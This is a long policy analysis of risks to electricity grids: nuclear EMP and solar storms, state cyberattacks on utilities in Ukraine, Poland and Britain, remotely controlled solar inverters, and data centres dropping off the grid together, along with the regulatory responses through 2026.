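The only direct observations of HEMP come from nuclear tests carried out before the 1963 test ban ended such experiments. In July 1962 the United States exploded a weapon high above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. In Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away, a few hundred street lights went out and burglar alarms sounded, but the islands' grid kept running. Later that year the Soviet Union carried out tests above Kazakhstan. Russian accounts published decades later describe damage to a long telephone line, the shutdown of a buried power cable and a fire at a power plant.

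These tests are weak evidence about a modern grid, and it isn't obvious whether they would lead us to overestimate or underestimate the damage. Equipment in 1962 was mostly electromechanical and much less sensitive to E1 than microchips are. Hawaii also had no long transmission lines for E3 to act on. The Soviet tests are more relevant because they took place over a large land mass, but there is little public information about them.

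Solar storms provide better evidence about slow currents. On 13 March 1989 a storm hit Quebec, whose grid carries power from northern dams along very long lines over poorly conducting rock. Harmonics from saturated transformers tripped seven devices supporting the voltage, and about ninety seconds later the grid collapsed. Six million people lost power, most for about nine hours. The total was roughly 54 million person-hours, far fewer than in the blackouts of 2003 and 2025. The storm also damaged a large transformer at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, far from the blackout.

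The storm of May 2024 was the strongest in about two decades. It disrupted satellite navigation and induced currents in many grids, but no large blackout followed. The storm was smaller than the one in 1989, and operators had better procedures than they did then, along with a day or more of warning.

Scientists often compare solar storms using the Dst index, which measures in nanotesla how much a storm weakens Earth's magnetic field near the equator. The index fell to about −410 in May 2024 and to −589 in March 1989. Published estimates for the storm of September 1859, the largest on record, run from roughly −850 to −1,760, which would make it one and a half to three times as strong as the 1989 storm. The range is wide because few instruments were recording in 1859 and some went off the scale. The storm drove enough current through telegraph wires, the only long conductors at the time, that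 some operators could send messages with their batteries disconnected.

The index is also an imperfect guide to grid damage, which depends on how fast the field changes locally. A repeat of the 1859 storm could plausibly cause voltage collapse in several regions at once. The number of transformers it would destroy is harder to estimate because its strongest surges might last anywhere from minutes to hours.

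### What EPRI found

The most detailed public study of HEMP and the American grid is EPRI's, which began in April 2016 with 63 utilities. *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview* (Horton, 2019) summarises its design. Los Alamos National Laboratory supplied an E1 field peaking at 25 kV/m, which EPRI also scaled up to 50 kV/m. One laboratory injected voltage pulses directly into the terminals of digital relays, and another exposed equipment to the radiated field. Researchers then compared the voltages at which devices failed with those that models predicted in a real substation.

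Relays failed at lower injected voltages than the researchers had expected, and the models predicted higher voltages on the cables. But the relays withstood direct radiation better than expected. EPRI estimated that a relay would fail or malfunction at about 5% of the line terminals in an interconnection at the lower field strength and about 15% at the higher.

For E3, EPRI simulated a single explosion over each of eleven locations, with a peak field of 35 V/km. It found that the voltage could collapse across several states, but that few transformers would overheat, because E3 is too short. When it combined the pulses, it concluded that damaged electronics could seriously slow recovery. It rejected the idea of a nationwide blackout lasting months or years. Horton expects recovery to resemble that from past blackouts if utilities have protected their substations against E1, but most have not.

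EPRI's *Updated Late-Time High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (E3 HEMP) Transformer Thermal Assessment* (2022) calculated the currents in tens of thousands of transformers. It fed each current into 89 models of how different transformer designs heat up, up from five in 2019, and kept the hottest result for each transformer. It assumed that the voltage never collapses, so the heating continues to the end of the pulse. It then counted the transformers that exceeded temperature limits, which it set lower for those in poor condition.

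| Map of the field | Peak field | Heating models | Transformers at risk, worst location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | 35 V/km | 5 | 21 |
| Los Alamos | 35 V/km | 89 | 49 |
| EMP Commission | 25 V/km | 89 | 1 |
| EMP Commission | 50 V/km | 89 | 8 |

The jump from 21 to 49 came from a single transformer design. If every transformer were in good condition, the worst case would be 11 transformers instead of 49. EPRI concludes that the immediate loss of hundreds of transformers is unlikely. It did not calculate how losing 49 would affect the grid, which would depend heavily on where they were.

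### Why the critics expect far worse

Congress established the EMP Commission in legislation for fiscal year 2001 to assess the threat, and the commission issued its last report in 2017. Humphreys writes that its members have generally presented HEMP as an existential threat to the United States, and some have claimed that most Americans would die. The commission's supporters attacked EPRI's work early. In *Comments submitted in FERC Dockets RM18-1-000 and AD18-7-000*, Mabee (2018) sent the federal energy regulator three of the commission's reports to rebut what he called the industry's "false science".

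The fullest reply to the 2019 study is the Electromagnetic Defense Task Force's *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report*. The task force has more than 360 members from the military, government, national laboratories, universities and industry. The review's main arguments concern the strength of the field, the number of weapons and the parts of the grid that EPRI left out.

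The EMP Commission recommended planning for a peak E3 field of 85 V/km, which it derived from Soviet test data that Russia had shared. EPRI's 35 V/km is 41% of that. The task force also says that EPRI chose explosions that would not produce the strongest possible fields.

EPRI's 2022 results partly answer this objection. Using the commission's map of how the field varies from place to place, EPRI found fewer transformers at risk at 50 V/km than it did with the Los Alamos map at 35 V/km. The Los Alamos field covers a much larger area and its direction changes over time, so comparing peak values alone is misleading. But EPRI did not run the commission's map at 85 V/km. When it doubled the field from 25 to 50 V/km, the worst case rose from one transformer to eight, so damage can grow faster than the field and could exceed eight transformers at 85 V/km. However, 85 V/km is more than three times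 the 25 V/km that the Department of Energy considers the current threat.

A bigger gap is that EPRI modelled only one explosion in both 2019 and 2022. The task force notes that an attacker with several weapons could cover more of the country, hit damaged equipment again, or strike after utilities had used up their spare relays. A state willing to start a nuclear war to disable a grid would have little reason to stop at one weapon, so EPRI's results apply to the smaller end of the range of possible attacks.

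The two sides also disagree about how much voltage a relay can take. According to the task force, tests for the EMP Commission found malfunctions and some damage at 3,000 to 5,000 volts, whereas EPRI's relays began to fail at about 15,000. The commission's contractor reported its tests in 2003, so the difference may partly reflect the age of the equipment. EPRI did not publish the makes and models it tested, so outsiders cannot check this. More than a million such relays are in service.

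The task force finds EPRI's forecast of the blackout's size hard to believe. EPRI predicted a loss of 27,870 megawatts in the Eastern Interconnection, less than half of what was lost in the 2003 blackout. That blackout began with the loss of a few lines, while a HEMP would disable relays at thousands of points simultaneously. This is a good argument that the blackout would be larger than EPRI estimated, and EPRI called its own finding on E1 inconclusive because nobody knows how damaged relays would behave. It is a weaker argument about how long the blackout would last, since the 2003 blackout covered a wide area but left most of the grid's equipment intact.

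The task force has a reason to expect more damage. It warns that if E1 disables the relays, they can't disconnect transformers when E3 arrives. EPRI's 2022 calculation already accounts for the resulting heating, because it leaves every transformer connected throughout. But it doesn't cover damage from short circuits that disabled relays would fail to clear.

Each side also accuses the other of poor science, and each has some stake in the dispute. Utilities fund EPRI, and Humphreys writes that industry generally wants to avoid expensive mandates for unproven technology. The task force relies heavily on the EMP Commission, whose conclusions it is defending. The federal government has kept working with EPRI, which wrote the Department of Energy's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Waveform Application Guide* (2023).

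### Local wires and power plants

EPRI's 2019 study covered transmission lines and substations but, as the American Public Power Association notes, left out power plants, nuclear reactors, distribution systems and customers' equipment. Horton told the EPRI Journal, in *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*, "we don't want people to conclude that EPRI has solved the HEMP problem." The critics are right that the study alone can't support a conclusion about the whole country's power supply.

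EPRI's *Assessment and Mitigation of High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Impacts on Distribution Systems*, a July 2021 announcement of a two-year project, describes preliminary research suggesting that E1 could damage or disrupt electronics and insulation over wide areas. Local lines have weaker insulation than transmission lines, so E1 can more easily cause a flashover, an arc across the surface of an insulator.

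*Study on Failure of 10 kV Primary Devices* (2025), by researchers in Xi'an, China, models the effect of E1 from a large weapon on a typical urban network of 10,000-volt lines. In the worst-hit area, up to 12.7% of insulators and 96% of unprotected small transformers failed. Even when only 5% of transformers were unprotected, the average customer there had a 41.6% chance of losing power. The chance exceeded 30% across about 1.26 million square kilometres, nearly twice the area of Texas. Insulators caused more outages than transformers because one failed insulator anywhere along a line can cut it.

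The model leaves out damage to electronics and any cascade on the main grid, so the real blackout could be worse. It is a weaker guide to how long the power would stay off, because it counts every flashover as a failure, although lines often return to service soon after lightning causes one. It also treats one city district as typical of a huge area. The results suggest that many homes could lose power even if the transmission grid survived, but they don't show that the outages would last for months.

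Less is publicly known about power plants. In November 2020 EPRI was testing the instruments and controls of black-start units, the plants that restart a dead grid, but gave no results. These tests could matter more than any others, because intact transformers are of little use if the plants needed to re-energise them can't start.

### Protection, cost and current rules

Utilities can protect against E1 with measures familiar to electrical engineers. They can fit surge protectors and filters, shield and ground control cables, replace some of them with optical fibre, and put electronics in metal-clad buildings. According to T&D World, these measures protected relays from fields of up to 50 kV/m in EPRI's evaluation. EPRI then began trials at 19 substations. By November 2020, one in Texas was in service and 14 others had moved from assessment to design. The Department of Energy has since funded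 further pilot projects, including two at power plants, one on a distribution system and one on a gas pipeline.

Protecting against E3 and solar storms requires other equipment. A capacitor between a transformer and the ground lets alternating current through but blocks direct current. It can also divert the induced current into neighbouring transformers, so engineers have to plan for the whole network. EPRI's lower count for transformers in good condition indicates that good maintenance helps too.

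Reliable cost figures are scarce, and EPRI ran its trials partly to obtain them. EPRI Journal (2017) reported that a control room costs tens of millions of dollars and that protecting it against HEMP raises the price significantly. Retrofitting old substations probably costs more than building shielding into new ones. Humphreys suggests favouring new technology over hardening equipment that will soon be obsolete. Few companies have acted so far. Of eleven electricity suppliers that answered congressional auditors' questions about HEMP, only three had studied what it might do to their networks.

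NERC's binding rules require transmission operators to have plans for a solar storm. With a day's warning, they can postpone maintenance, bring more reactive power reserves online and reduce the load on vulnerable transformers. NERC's planning standard, TPL-007, also requires utilities to model a storm of about once-in-a-century strength. Its reference electric field is 8 V/km, the value in the example above, which utilities adjust for their latitude and local rock. They must check for overheating in any transformer that would carry 75 amperes or more of storm-induced current per phase, and draw up a corrective plan if their part of the grid would fail the test.

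No federal rule required utilities to harden the grid against HEMP when Humphreys wrote in 2022. The plans for solar storms offer only partial protection, because they depend on a warning that may not come before a nuclear attack and do nothing about E1. NERC told Congress in 2012 that defending against a HEMP was the federal government's job because it would be an act of war. But private companies own most of the equipment, so the government has relied on them to protect it voluntarily.

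### Who could cause a HEMP

To cause a HEMP, an attacker needs a nuclear weapon and a missile to carry it above the atmosphere. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and not all of them could reach the United States. No terrorist group is known to have either. An attacker would risk retaliation from a nuclear power, because a blackout on land would not disable missile submarines at sea. A HEMP therefore seems most likely as part of a wider nuclear war, in which the loss of the grid would be one disaster among several. Some analysts have discussed using a HEMP as a last resort against a rogue AI.

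Devices that create a pulse without a nuclear explosion act only locally. They release far less energy than a nuclear explosion, and their field roughly halves each time the distance doubles. E1 covers a large area because it radiates from a vast layer of the atmosphere high overhead. A portable device also cannot disturb the Earth's magnetic field, so it produces no E3.

AI does little to remove these barriers. It might help a state plan an attack, but it can't give anyone a warhead or a missile. A cyberattack on a grid doesn't require that hardware.

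## Intrusions into the computers that control power plants and substations

Computers open and close circuit breakers, adjust generators and collect the readings grid operators rely on, so an attacker who takes control of them can black out a city from another country. Hackers cut power to customers in Ukraine this way in 2015 and 2016, and both times it was back within hours. More recent attacks in Poland and Britain shut down equipment, but apparently nobody lost electricity.

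### From the office network to the circuit breaker

Utilities usually arrange their computers in layers. The office network handles email, billing and customer records. Below it, the control room's computers show operators the state of the grid and pass on their commands. The bottom layer consists of field controllers, small computers in substations and power plants that open breakers, run turbines and report measurements. Dams use similar controllers. Engineers call the two lower layers operational technology. Firewalls between the layers should stop someone who breaks into the office network from operating a breaker.

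Many attacks on utilities affect only the office network, which is costly but doesn't cut power. An intrusion at a Colorado electric cooperative in October 2026 disrupted its billing and telephones, according to DysruptionHub's *Network intrusion disrupts Sangre de Cristo Electric Association services in Colorado* (2026). A ransomware gang claimed to have stolen data.

*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training institute SANS and the American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, divides an attack on a control system into two stages. The attackers first break in and study the system, then use it to affect physical equipment. The second stage requires detailed knowledge of the particular site, including what its safety devices will do.

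Even a successful second stage may cause only a short outage. Crews can often close a breaker by hand, and the grid's reserves cover the loss of a single plant. To keep the power off for weeks, attackers would probably have to strike many sites at once and then obstruct repairs or destroy large machines.

In theory, intruders in a control system should be easy to spot because, as Knake points out, industrial controllers perform few functions and communicate with few other devices, in routine patterns. But many controllers run on old computers that were not designed with security in mind and cannot be updated.

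### The attacks in Ukraine, Poland and Britain

| Attack | What the attackers reached | Customers without power | Duration | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Control systems of three distribution companies | About 225,000 | Up to about six hours | Manual operation |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | A transmission substation | Part of Kyiv | About an hour | Manual operation |
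| Poland, December 2025 | At least 30 wind and solar farms and two heat-and-power plants | None | Brief shutdown of one turbine | Security software, backups, the farms' small share of supply |
| Britain, July 2026 | One small power plant | None reported | Plant offline for four days | The plant's tiny share of supply |

The first of these attacks took place in Ukraine on the afternoon of 23 December 2015. Attackers struck three regional distribution companies within half an hour of each other and opened breakers by remote control, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* by CISA, the US cyber defence agency. SANS and E-ISAC report that one company lost 30 substations for three hours. *When the Lights Went Out* (2016), by the consultancy Booz Allen, puts the outage at six hours.

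The attackers also tried to slow the recovery. They erased computers, disabled communication devices at substations and, in one case, flooded a call centre with thousands of calls so that customers could not report outages. The companies switched to manual operation and restored power the same day. But their control systems had not fully recovered when CISA published its account two months later, so they were less able to handle another disturbance.

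Even counting four people per customer, six hours without power for 225,000 customers in Ukraine is 5.4 million person-hours, a tenth of the total for Quebec's outage in the 1989 solar storm. SANS and E-ISAC rate the effect on Ukraine's power system as low, although the effect on the companies was serious. The American investigators relied mainly on interviews and could not examine the technical evidence themselves, but the accounts they collected agreed with each other and with documents.

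A year later attackers hit a transmission substation and blacked out part of Kyiv. This time they used malware built for industrial control systems. CISA's *CrashOverride Malware* (2017) describes the malware as highly capable. The US government attributes both attacks to Russian state hackers. The second was more automated and reached a higher level of the grid, but the power was out for only about an hour. Dragos, an industrial security company, later argued that the attackers had also meant to cause physical damage but failed.

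The Polish attacks took place on 29 December 2025, during a spell of cold and snowstorms. They hit at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency response team. The attackers ruined controllers at the farms, and the distribution companies lost contact with the sites. The farms kept generating power, although the attackers had enough access to interrupt it. CERT Polska reports that losing all 30 farms at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid that day.

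The first signs of intruders at the large heat-and-power plant dated from March. When the attackers tried to erase the plant's data in December, security software detected and blocked the malware.

A second, smaller plant fared worse. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, reports that attackers explored its network for a week, then stopped its steam turbine and water treatment system. Staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups while the attackers were still in the network. None of the roughly 50,000 residents who depend on the plant lost heat. The plant first blamed the shutdown on contractors who were doing maintenance at the time, and CERT Polska investigated only because it knew of the other attacks. Other plants may have mistaken sabotage for ordinary faults, so public records probably understate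 the number of attacks.

*Poland Stops Cyberattacks on Energy Infrastructure* (2026), a Polish government statement from January, reported "no blackout or other negative consequences". That was true for customers, but not for the owners of the damaged controllers or the stopped turbine. Prime Minister Donald Tusk blamed groups linked to Russian services, but investigators disagree about which service. CERT Polska named a group linked to the FSB, Russia's domestic security agency, according to Paganini's *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* (2026). Dragos blamed a group that overlaps with a military intelligence unit, according to a news item on SoylentNews.

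Less is known about the British case. The government has confirmed that a cyberattack affected a "small-scale energy generator", but has not identified the plant or blamed anyone. The Telegraph newspaper is the source for the four-day shutdown and the link to Iran, according to *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* (Stan, 2026). The Financial Times described the site as a peaker plant, a type that often runs for only a few hours a week, so the plant may have lost very little output in four days offline. *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026) reports no noticeable effect on the national supply. Without a technical report, outsiders can't tell whether the hackers stopped the plant or its owners shut it down as a precaution.

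Russia has hackers experienced in attacking grids, but it has caused its most lasting blackouts in Ukraine with explosives. When Russian hackers defaced the website of Kyiv's electricity distributor in December 2026, residents were already enduring prolonged outages, which *Russian hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages* (Antoniuk, 2026) attributes to Russian strikes on energy infrastructure. This is some evidence that long outages are hard to cause by hacking alone, though a state that isn't openly at war may not be willing to use missiles.

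### What the Aurora test showed about physical damage

In 2007 engineers at Idaho National Laboratory, an American government research centre, tested whether digital commands alone could wreck a generator. In the Aurora test, as it became known, a diesel generator of about 2 megawatts shook, smoked and broke down beyond use. The test showed that a cyberattack can destroy heavy machinery as well as switch it off. Such damage can prolong a blackout. Crews can reset a breaker in minutes, but permanently damaged equipment can take months or years to replace, according to the *Petition for Rulemaking* from Resilient Societies, an American advocacy group.

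The test is weaker evidence about attacks on a whole grid. The engineers destroyed one small machine, with full access to it and as much time as they needed to prepare. Units at large power stations can produce several hundred times as much power, and attackers would have to damage many of them before the utilities could react. Protective hardware can block dangerous conditions even if attackers control the software. Knake suggests building some functions into circuit boards that nobody can alter remotely.

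The attackers in Ukraine and Poland permanently damaged some equipment, but only small electronics such as communication devices and controllers. No public account of these attacks describes the loss of a large generator or transformer. Still, an attacker might not need to damage a large share of the grid. In the Lloyd's blackout scenario, the attackers had to disable only 10% of the generators they targeted.

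### Why a state might break in and wait

Some intruders have done little with their access. In February 2024, CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI confirmed in *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* that a Chinese state-sponsored group called Volt Typhoon had broken into American communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was positioning itself to disrupt operational technology in a future crisis or war.

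They based this on the group's behaviour. Its choice of victims made little sense for ordinary espionage. Once inside, it mostly explored the network and renewed its stolen passwords, and it had been in some networks for at least five years. Most of the known intrusions were in office networks, but in one confirmed case the group had entered a control system and could have moved on to a second. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA, 2024) described the group's activity as a strategic shift from espionage towards preparing disruptive attacks, which could endanger civilians and hinder the military.

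The group has remained active. Robert Lee, who runs Dragos, said that in 2025 the group got inside the "control loop" of American utilities, the systems that manage their physical processes, according to SoylentNews. Dragos sells protection against such attacks, so his claim should be treated with some caution, but it fits what the agencies found earlier. In October 2026 researchers at Lumen, a telecommunications company, described a constantly changing network of hacked devices that Volt Typhoon used to hide its most sensitive intrusions (Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network* (2026)).

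Most targets of that campaign were government bodies, defence contractors and universities. The targets were concentrated in Hawaii, California and Texas, which Lumen took as a sign of preparation for a conflict in the Indo-Pacific. The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026) also relays a report, based on two anonymous sources, that several utilities had dealt with problems related to Volt Typhoon over the past year.

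A state with access has reason to wait because access is hard to use twice. An attack prompts the victim to investigate, evict the intruders and warn other utilities. In peacetime it also invites retaliation, and Knake thinks the United States would probably respond to a large attack on its grid with conventional military force. Once a war has begun, that threat deters much less, and a blackout could delay the victim's troops or distract its government. Access may be useful even if the state never uses it, because an adversary that suspects its grid has been compromised may act more cautiously.

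But waiting also has drawbacks. Attackers lose access when utilities replace equipment or change passwords, which helps to explain why Volt Typhoon keeps returning to the same victims. They also can't fully rehearse on a live grid without risking discovery. Knake adds that some industrial control systems are so fragile that exploring them could cause accidental damage, which the victim might mistake for a deliberate attack.

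Alexander Fitzsimmons, a senior energy official, told McDonnell (2026, *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*) that the United States had not had a large-scale breach of its grid by March 2026. But he thought hackers had probably already entered the office networks of critical infrastructure and were waiting to act at a time of their choosing. If he is right, the lack of major attacks so far reflects the intruders' intentions more than their abilities.

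### How well the defences work

The standard defence is segmentation, or dividing a network so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach another. After the 2015 attack, CISA advised utilities to separate control systems from outside networks, limit remote access and, where possible, use links that carry data in only one direction. Polish distribution companies restrict the kind of connection wind and solar farms can use, and CERT Polska thinks this made it harder for attackers to move from a hacked farm into a company's own network. But the smaller heat-and-power plant shared a communications network with other energy sites, and the attackers reached the plant through it. CERT Polska now recommends treating such networks as if they were outside the plant's defences.

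Attackers got past some of the barriers in each of these cases. That doesn't mean segmentation usually fails, because intrusions that it stops in the office network attract little attention. Segmentation is hard to maintain, though, because unstaffed sites need remote access for monitoring and repairs.

In its CI Fortify initiative, released in May 2026, CISA tells American utilities to plan for a conflict in which attackers already have some access to their control systems and outside help is unavailable. Utilities should be able to disconnect those systems from other networks and keep supplying essential customers for weeks or months, according to POWER's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift*. This would be difficult for companies whose control software runs in the cloud or whose suppliers manage their relays. Some systems also can't restart without contacting a licensing server.

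Manual operation did the most to shorten the outages in Ukraine. Knake reports that most experts expected it to be harder in the United States, where the grid is more complex and some newer equipment may have no manual controls. It also requires trained people at the substations, and the country has about 55,000 substations. Manual operation helps most with restoring power after an attack. It is too slow to stop a cascade like the one in Spain, which took seconds. Good backups also help with recovery, as they did at the smaller Polish plant.

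Differences between sites can also limit an attack. CERT Polska found that the attackers failed to damage operators' computers at wind and solar farms whose passwords differed from those at the other farms. At the smaller heat-and-power plant, they could not connect to some motor controllers, probably because they had not studied the devices well enough. Attackers have to prepare separately for each site when sites differ, although AI-written attack code may reduce that work. Large fleets of identical devices, such as solar inverters with the same software, lack this protection. Varied equipment is also more expensive to maintain, and a utility may struggle to keep all of it up to date. Using a different password at each site gives some of the benefit at little cost.

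Mandatory standards could spread these defences more widely, but they leave out many small sites. American federal rules left out local distribution when Knake wrote, and the 2015 attackers in Ukraine worked entirely through distribution companies. A government source quoted in BusinessToday's *Landmark hit* said the British plant was far too small to be legally required to report cyber incidents. Poland's government announced in January 2026 that it was finishing a law with stricter rules for risk management, control systems and incident response.

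There is a reasonable case for exempting small sites, because losing one rarely matters to the grid and compliance is expensive. Knake doubts that new requirements would improve security much unless regulators also let utilities raise their rates to pay for them. But small utilities sometimes supply important customers. Fitzsimmons worries most about rural utilities that serve military bases and may have only one IT worker. CISA likewise found that Volt Typhoon's victims included small organisations with limited security, some of which provided critical services to larger organisations or important locations. Exemptions based only on size would apply to utilities like these, so regulators also need to consider which customers a utility supplies and which other networks it connects to.

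## Solar inverters, batteries and data centres that act in unison

Exempting small sites from security rules makes sense if they fail one at a time. Suppose a grid gets 1,000 megawatts from a single plant that is out of service 2% of the time. If 1,000 one-megawatt plants with the same failure rate replace it, the average loss is still 20 megawatts, but the loss will almost never exceed 40. That result depends on the plants failing independently. If they all run the same software, one faulty update or stolen password could switch them all off, and the grid would lose 1,000 megawatts at once. The installed units of a popular product can also have more combined capacity than any single plant whose loss operators prepare for.

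Devices can act together without a link between them if they measure the same disturbance and react to it at the same threshold. Solar farms and data centres have both done this with no attacker involved.

### How inverters differ from rotating generators

Solar panels and batteries have no spinning rotor to supply inertia. They produce direct current, and an inverter turns it into alternating current by switching transistors on and off thousands of times a second. Software determines how much current the inverter supplies and when it stops. Most inverters are grid-following, which means they measure the grid's voltage and time their current to match. They contribute no inertia unless their software imitates it, and they can't work without a grid to follow.

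A rotating generator can briefly deliver several times its normal current during a fault, but an inverter's transistors can handle only slightly more than normal. Manufacturers therefore program inverters to disconnect when voltage or frequency looks abnormal. This may be sensible for one device but dangerous when many disconnect at once. German rules once required small solar systems to switch off as soon as the frequency reached 50.2 hertz. On a sunny day, these systems eventually produced far more than 3,000 megawatts, the largest sudden loss that the continental European grid is designed to survive. Germany had more than 300,000 systems adjusted to switch off in steps, at different frequencies.

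In August 2016, a line fault during a Californian wildfire caused solar farms to cut their output by about 1,200 megawatts, partly because their inverters misread a brief voltage distortion as a sharp drop in frequency. In 2025, plants in Spain disconnected together because of high voltage.

Regulators first responded with voluntary guidance. In 2019, PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of thirteen eastern and midwestern states and the District of Columbia, adopted guidelines for how inverters should stay connected during minor disturbances. In 2024, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) accepted changes that extend some of NERC's binding standards, from May 2026, to inverter-based plants of about 20 megawatts or more on lines of at least 60,000 volts. According to Mondaq's *NERC Proposes Which Reliability Standards Will Initially Be Applicable To Non-BES IBRs*, the changes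 leave out plants on local distribution wires, where nearly all rooftop solar connects.

### Remote access and the undocumented parts

Many inverters connect to the internet so that owners can check power output and manufacturers can diagnose faults and update software. The same connection may let the manufacturer change protection settings or switch the device off. A hacker who broke into the manufacturer's systems, or a government with power over the company, could then do this to a whole fleet. A fleet of 600,000 home inverters of 5 kilowatts each supplies 3,000 megawatts at full output.

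At night the same solar fleet supplies nothing, and on most days it produces well below its maximum. It probably also includes several models and software versions, and some offline devices. Batteries could be more useful to an attacker because they work at any hour. A battery that switches from full discharge to full charge removes its output and adds an equal amount of demand, so it shifts the balance of supply and demand by twice its rating.

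In 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices inside some Chinese-made solar inverters, as The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump declares national emergency over foreign power equipment* notes. Such a device could let someone bypass a utility's firewall. But Reuters relied on unnamed sources, did not name the manufacturers or say how many inverters were affected, and published no technical report that others could check. China's embassy in Washington rejected the accusation.

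A manufacturer might also have an innocent reason for leaving a radio undocumented. It might use the same circuit board in several products, or add a cellular radio for maintenance and forget to list it. An undocumented radio still makes a device less secure, because owners can't guard a connection they don't know about, but it is weak evidence of planned sabotage. A hostile manufacturer might not need hidden parts if customers have already given it remote access. Reuters also reported that in November 2024 someone in China had disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere, which led to a commercial dispute between two suppliers.

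The European Commission barred Chinese inverters from publicly funded energy projects in 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Trump Declares National Emergency, Bans Use Of Foreign Equipment*. The US Federal Communications Commission has also taken action against them.

### The US emergency order of 26 August 2026

President Trump declared a national emergency over foreign grid equipment on 26 August 2026. The White House order, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), is narrower than the ban some headlines described. It prohibits a new purchase or installation only if the energy secretary finds both that the equipment, or its software, maintenance or remote access, comes from a "covered foreign entity", and that the deal poses an undue risk of sabotage or supply disruption, an undue risk of catastrophic effects, or some other unacceptable risk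 to security.

The order therefore did not ban any particular product when Trump signed it. Mondaq's legal analysis, *Trump Executive Order Targets Foreign-Sourced Bulk-power Equipment, Expands Department Of Energy Authority*, also finds no immediate restrictions. Trump's earlier order of May 2020 did make some purchases illegal immediately, according to projectfinance.law's *Trump Bans More Power Equipment*.

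The new order covers entities tied to countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, and lets the secretary add others, though it names no country. It applies to inverters, batteries, relays and control systems in substations, control rooms and power stations. It excludes local distribution, so it appears not to cover most home inverters, which together could matter as much as a large power plant. The secretary may also order owners to isolate, disconnect or replace existing equipment, after considering the effect on reliability and whether secure replacements are available. The order set a 120-day deadline for rules, which falls on 24 December 2026.

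The White House text warns that foreign equipment "might have digital backdoors" but gives no example. It also argues that a trade dispute could cut off the supply, a risk that exists even if no device has a backdoor.

Restrictions on suppliers can't solve the whole problem, because inverters from a trusted company will still disconnect together if they share a bad setting. The danger in Germany and California came from such settings. Better security at small sites would help against hackers, regardless of who built the equipment. FERC has approved a rule that requires stronger password protection for remote users and intrusion detection for lower-risk grid computers. According to T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid*, the rule is meant to reduce the risk of coordinated attacks on many such systems.

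### Data centres that leave the grid together

Customers can cause the same problem in reverse when many of them stop drawing power at once. At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230,000-volt line in northern Virginia, an area with a dense cluster of data centres. Relays correctly disconnected the line, then reconnected it several times, as programmed, in case the fault had cleared. Each attempt caused another voltage dip. The area had six dips in 82 seconds, each to between 25% and 40% of normal voltage and lasting no more than 66 milliseconds.

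About 1,500 megawatts of demand dropped off the grid. Data centres have batteries that take over when the voltage dips, and many return to grid power once the voltage recovers. But some also count the dips, according to NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. After three dips within a minute, a typical scheme switches the site to backup power and keeps it there until someone reconnects it by hand. In this event, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and some 1,260 megawatts disconnected and stayed off the grid for hours.

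No single customer was large enough to have this effect. In the slides *Data Center Event*, Bauer (2025), of NERC, counts about 60 load points of 2 to 85 megawatts each, at 25 to 30 substations. Shalin Savalia, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, blames the industry's habit of copying standard designs from site to site. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, he argues that no individual setting was wrong, but that nobody had coordinated the data centres' protection with the way utilities reconnect lines.

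The frequency rose to only 60.047 hertz. Voltage reached 107% of normal, and operators had to disconnect equipment that was supporting it.

A similar event followed in February 2025. PJM puts it at about 1,500 megawatts, while NERC's chief engineer put it at 1,800, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*. On 22 July 2026, another line fault in northern Virginia led data centres to drop about 3,800 megawatts, nearly 4% of PJM's load. This time, the loss of the first 2,970 megawatts raised the voltage, which caused a second group of 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. PJM restored the balance within nine minutes by cutting generation.

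These events are less dangerous than losing the same amount of generation, because operators can usually reduce output quickly, whereas a shortage may force them to cut off customers. The data centres also kept running on their own power. But if they all returned to the grid at once, they would create a sudden shortage. The amount of demand that could disconnect at once is also growing, as PJM expects data centres to add 30 gigawatts to its peak demand between 2024 and 2030.

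### What regulators have required since 2024

NERC first set up a task force and, in September 2025, issued an alert with recommended practices. The replies showed that utilities generally lacked adequate procedures for data centres. NERC then issued its most serious type of alert on 4 May 2026. The alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), lists seven "essential actions", which include collecting data centres' protection settings, simulating their sudden loss, testing new sites and installing fault recorders. Utilities and grid operators had to report on their progress by 3 August but faced no penalty for not taking the actions. The alert imposed no obligations on data centres, which NERC did not yet regulate.

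On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest event, FERC made NERC's voluntary timetable binding. It ordered NERC to submit mandatory standards and a plan for registering data centres by the end of the year (The National Law Review, *FERC Directs NERC To File Reliability Standards That Apply To Data Centers*, 2026). The draft standards passed their final industry ballot by mid-October and cover sites of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100,000 volts or more (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026). NERC submitted its proposals to FERC in November.

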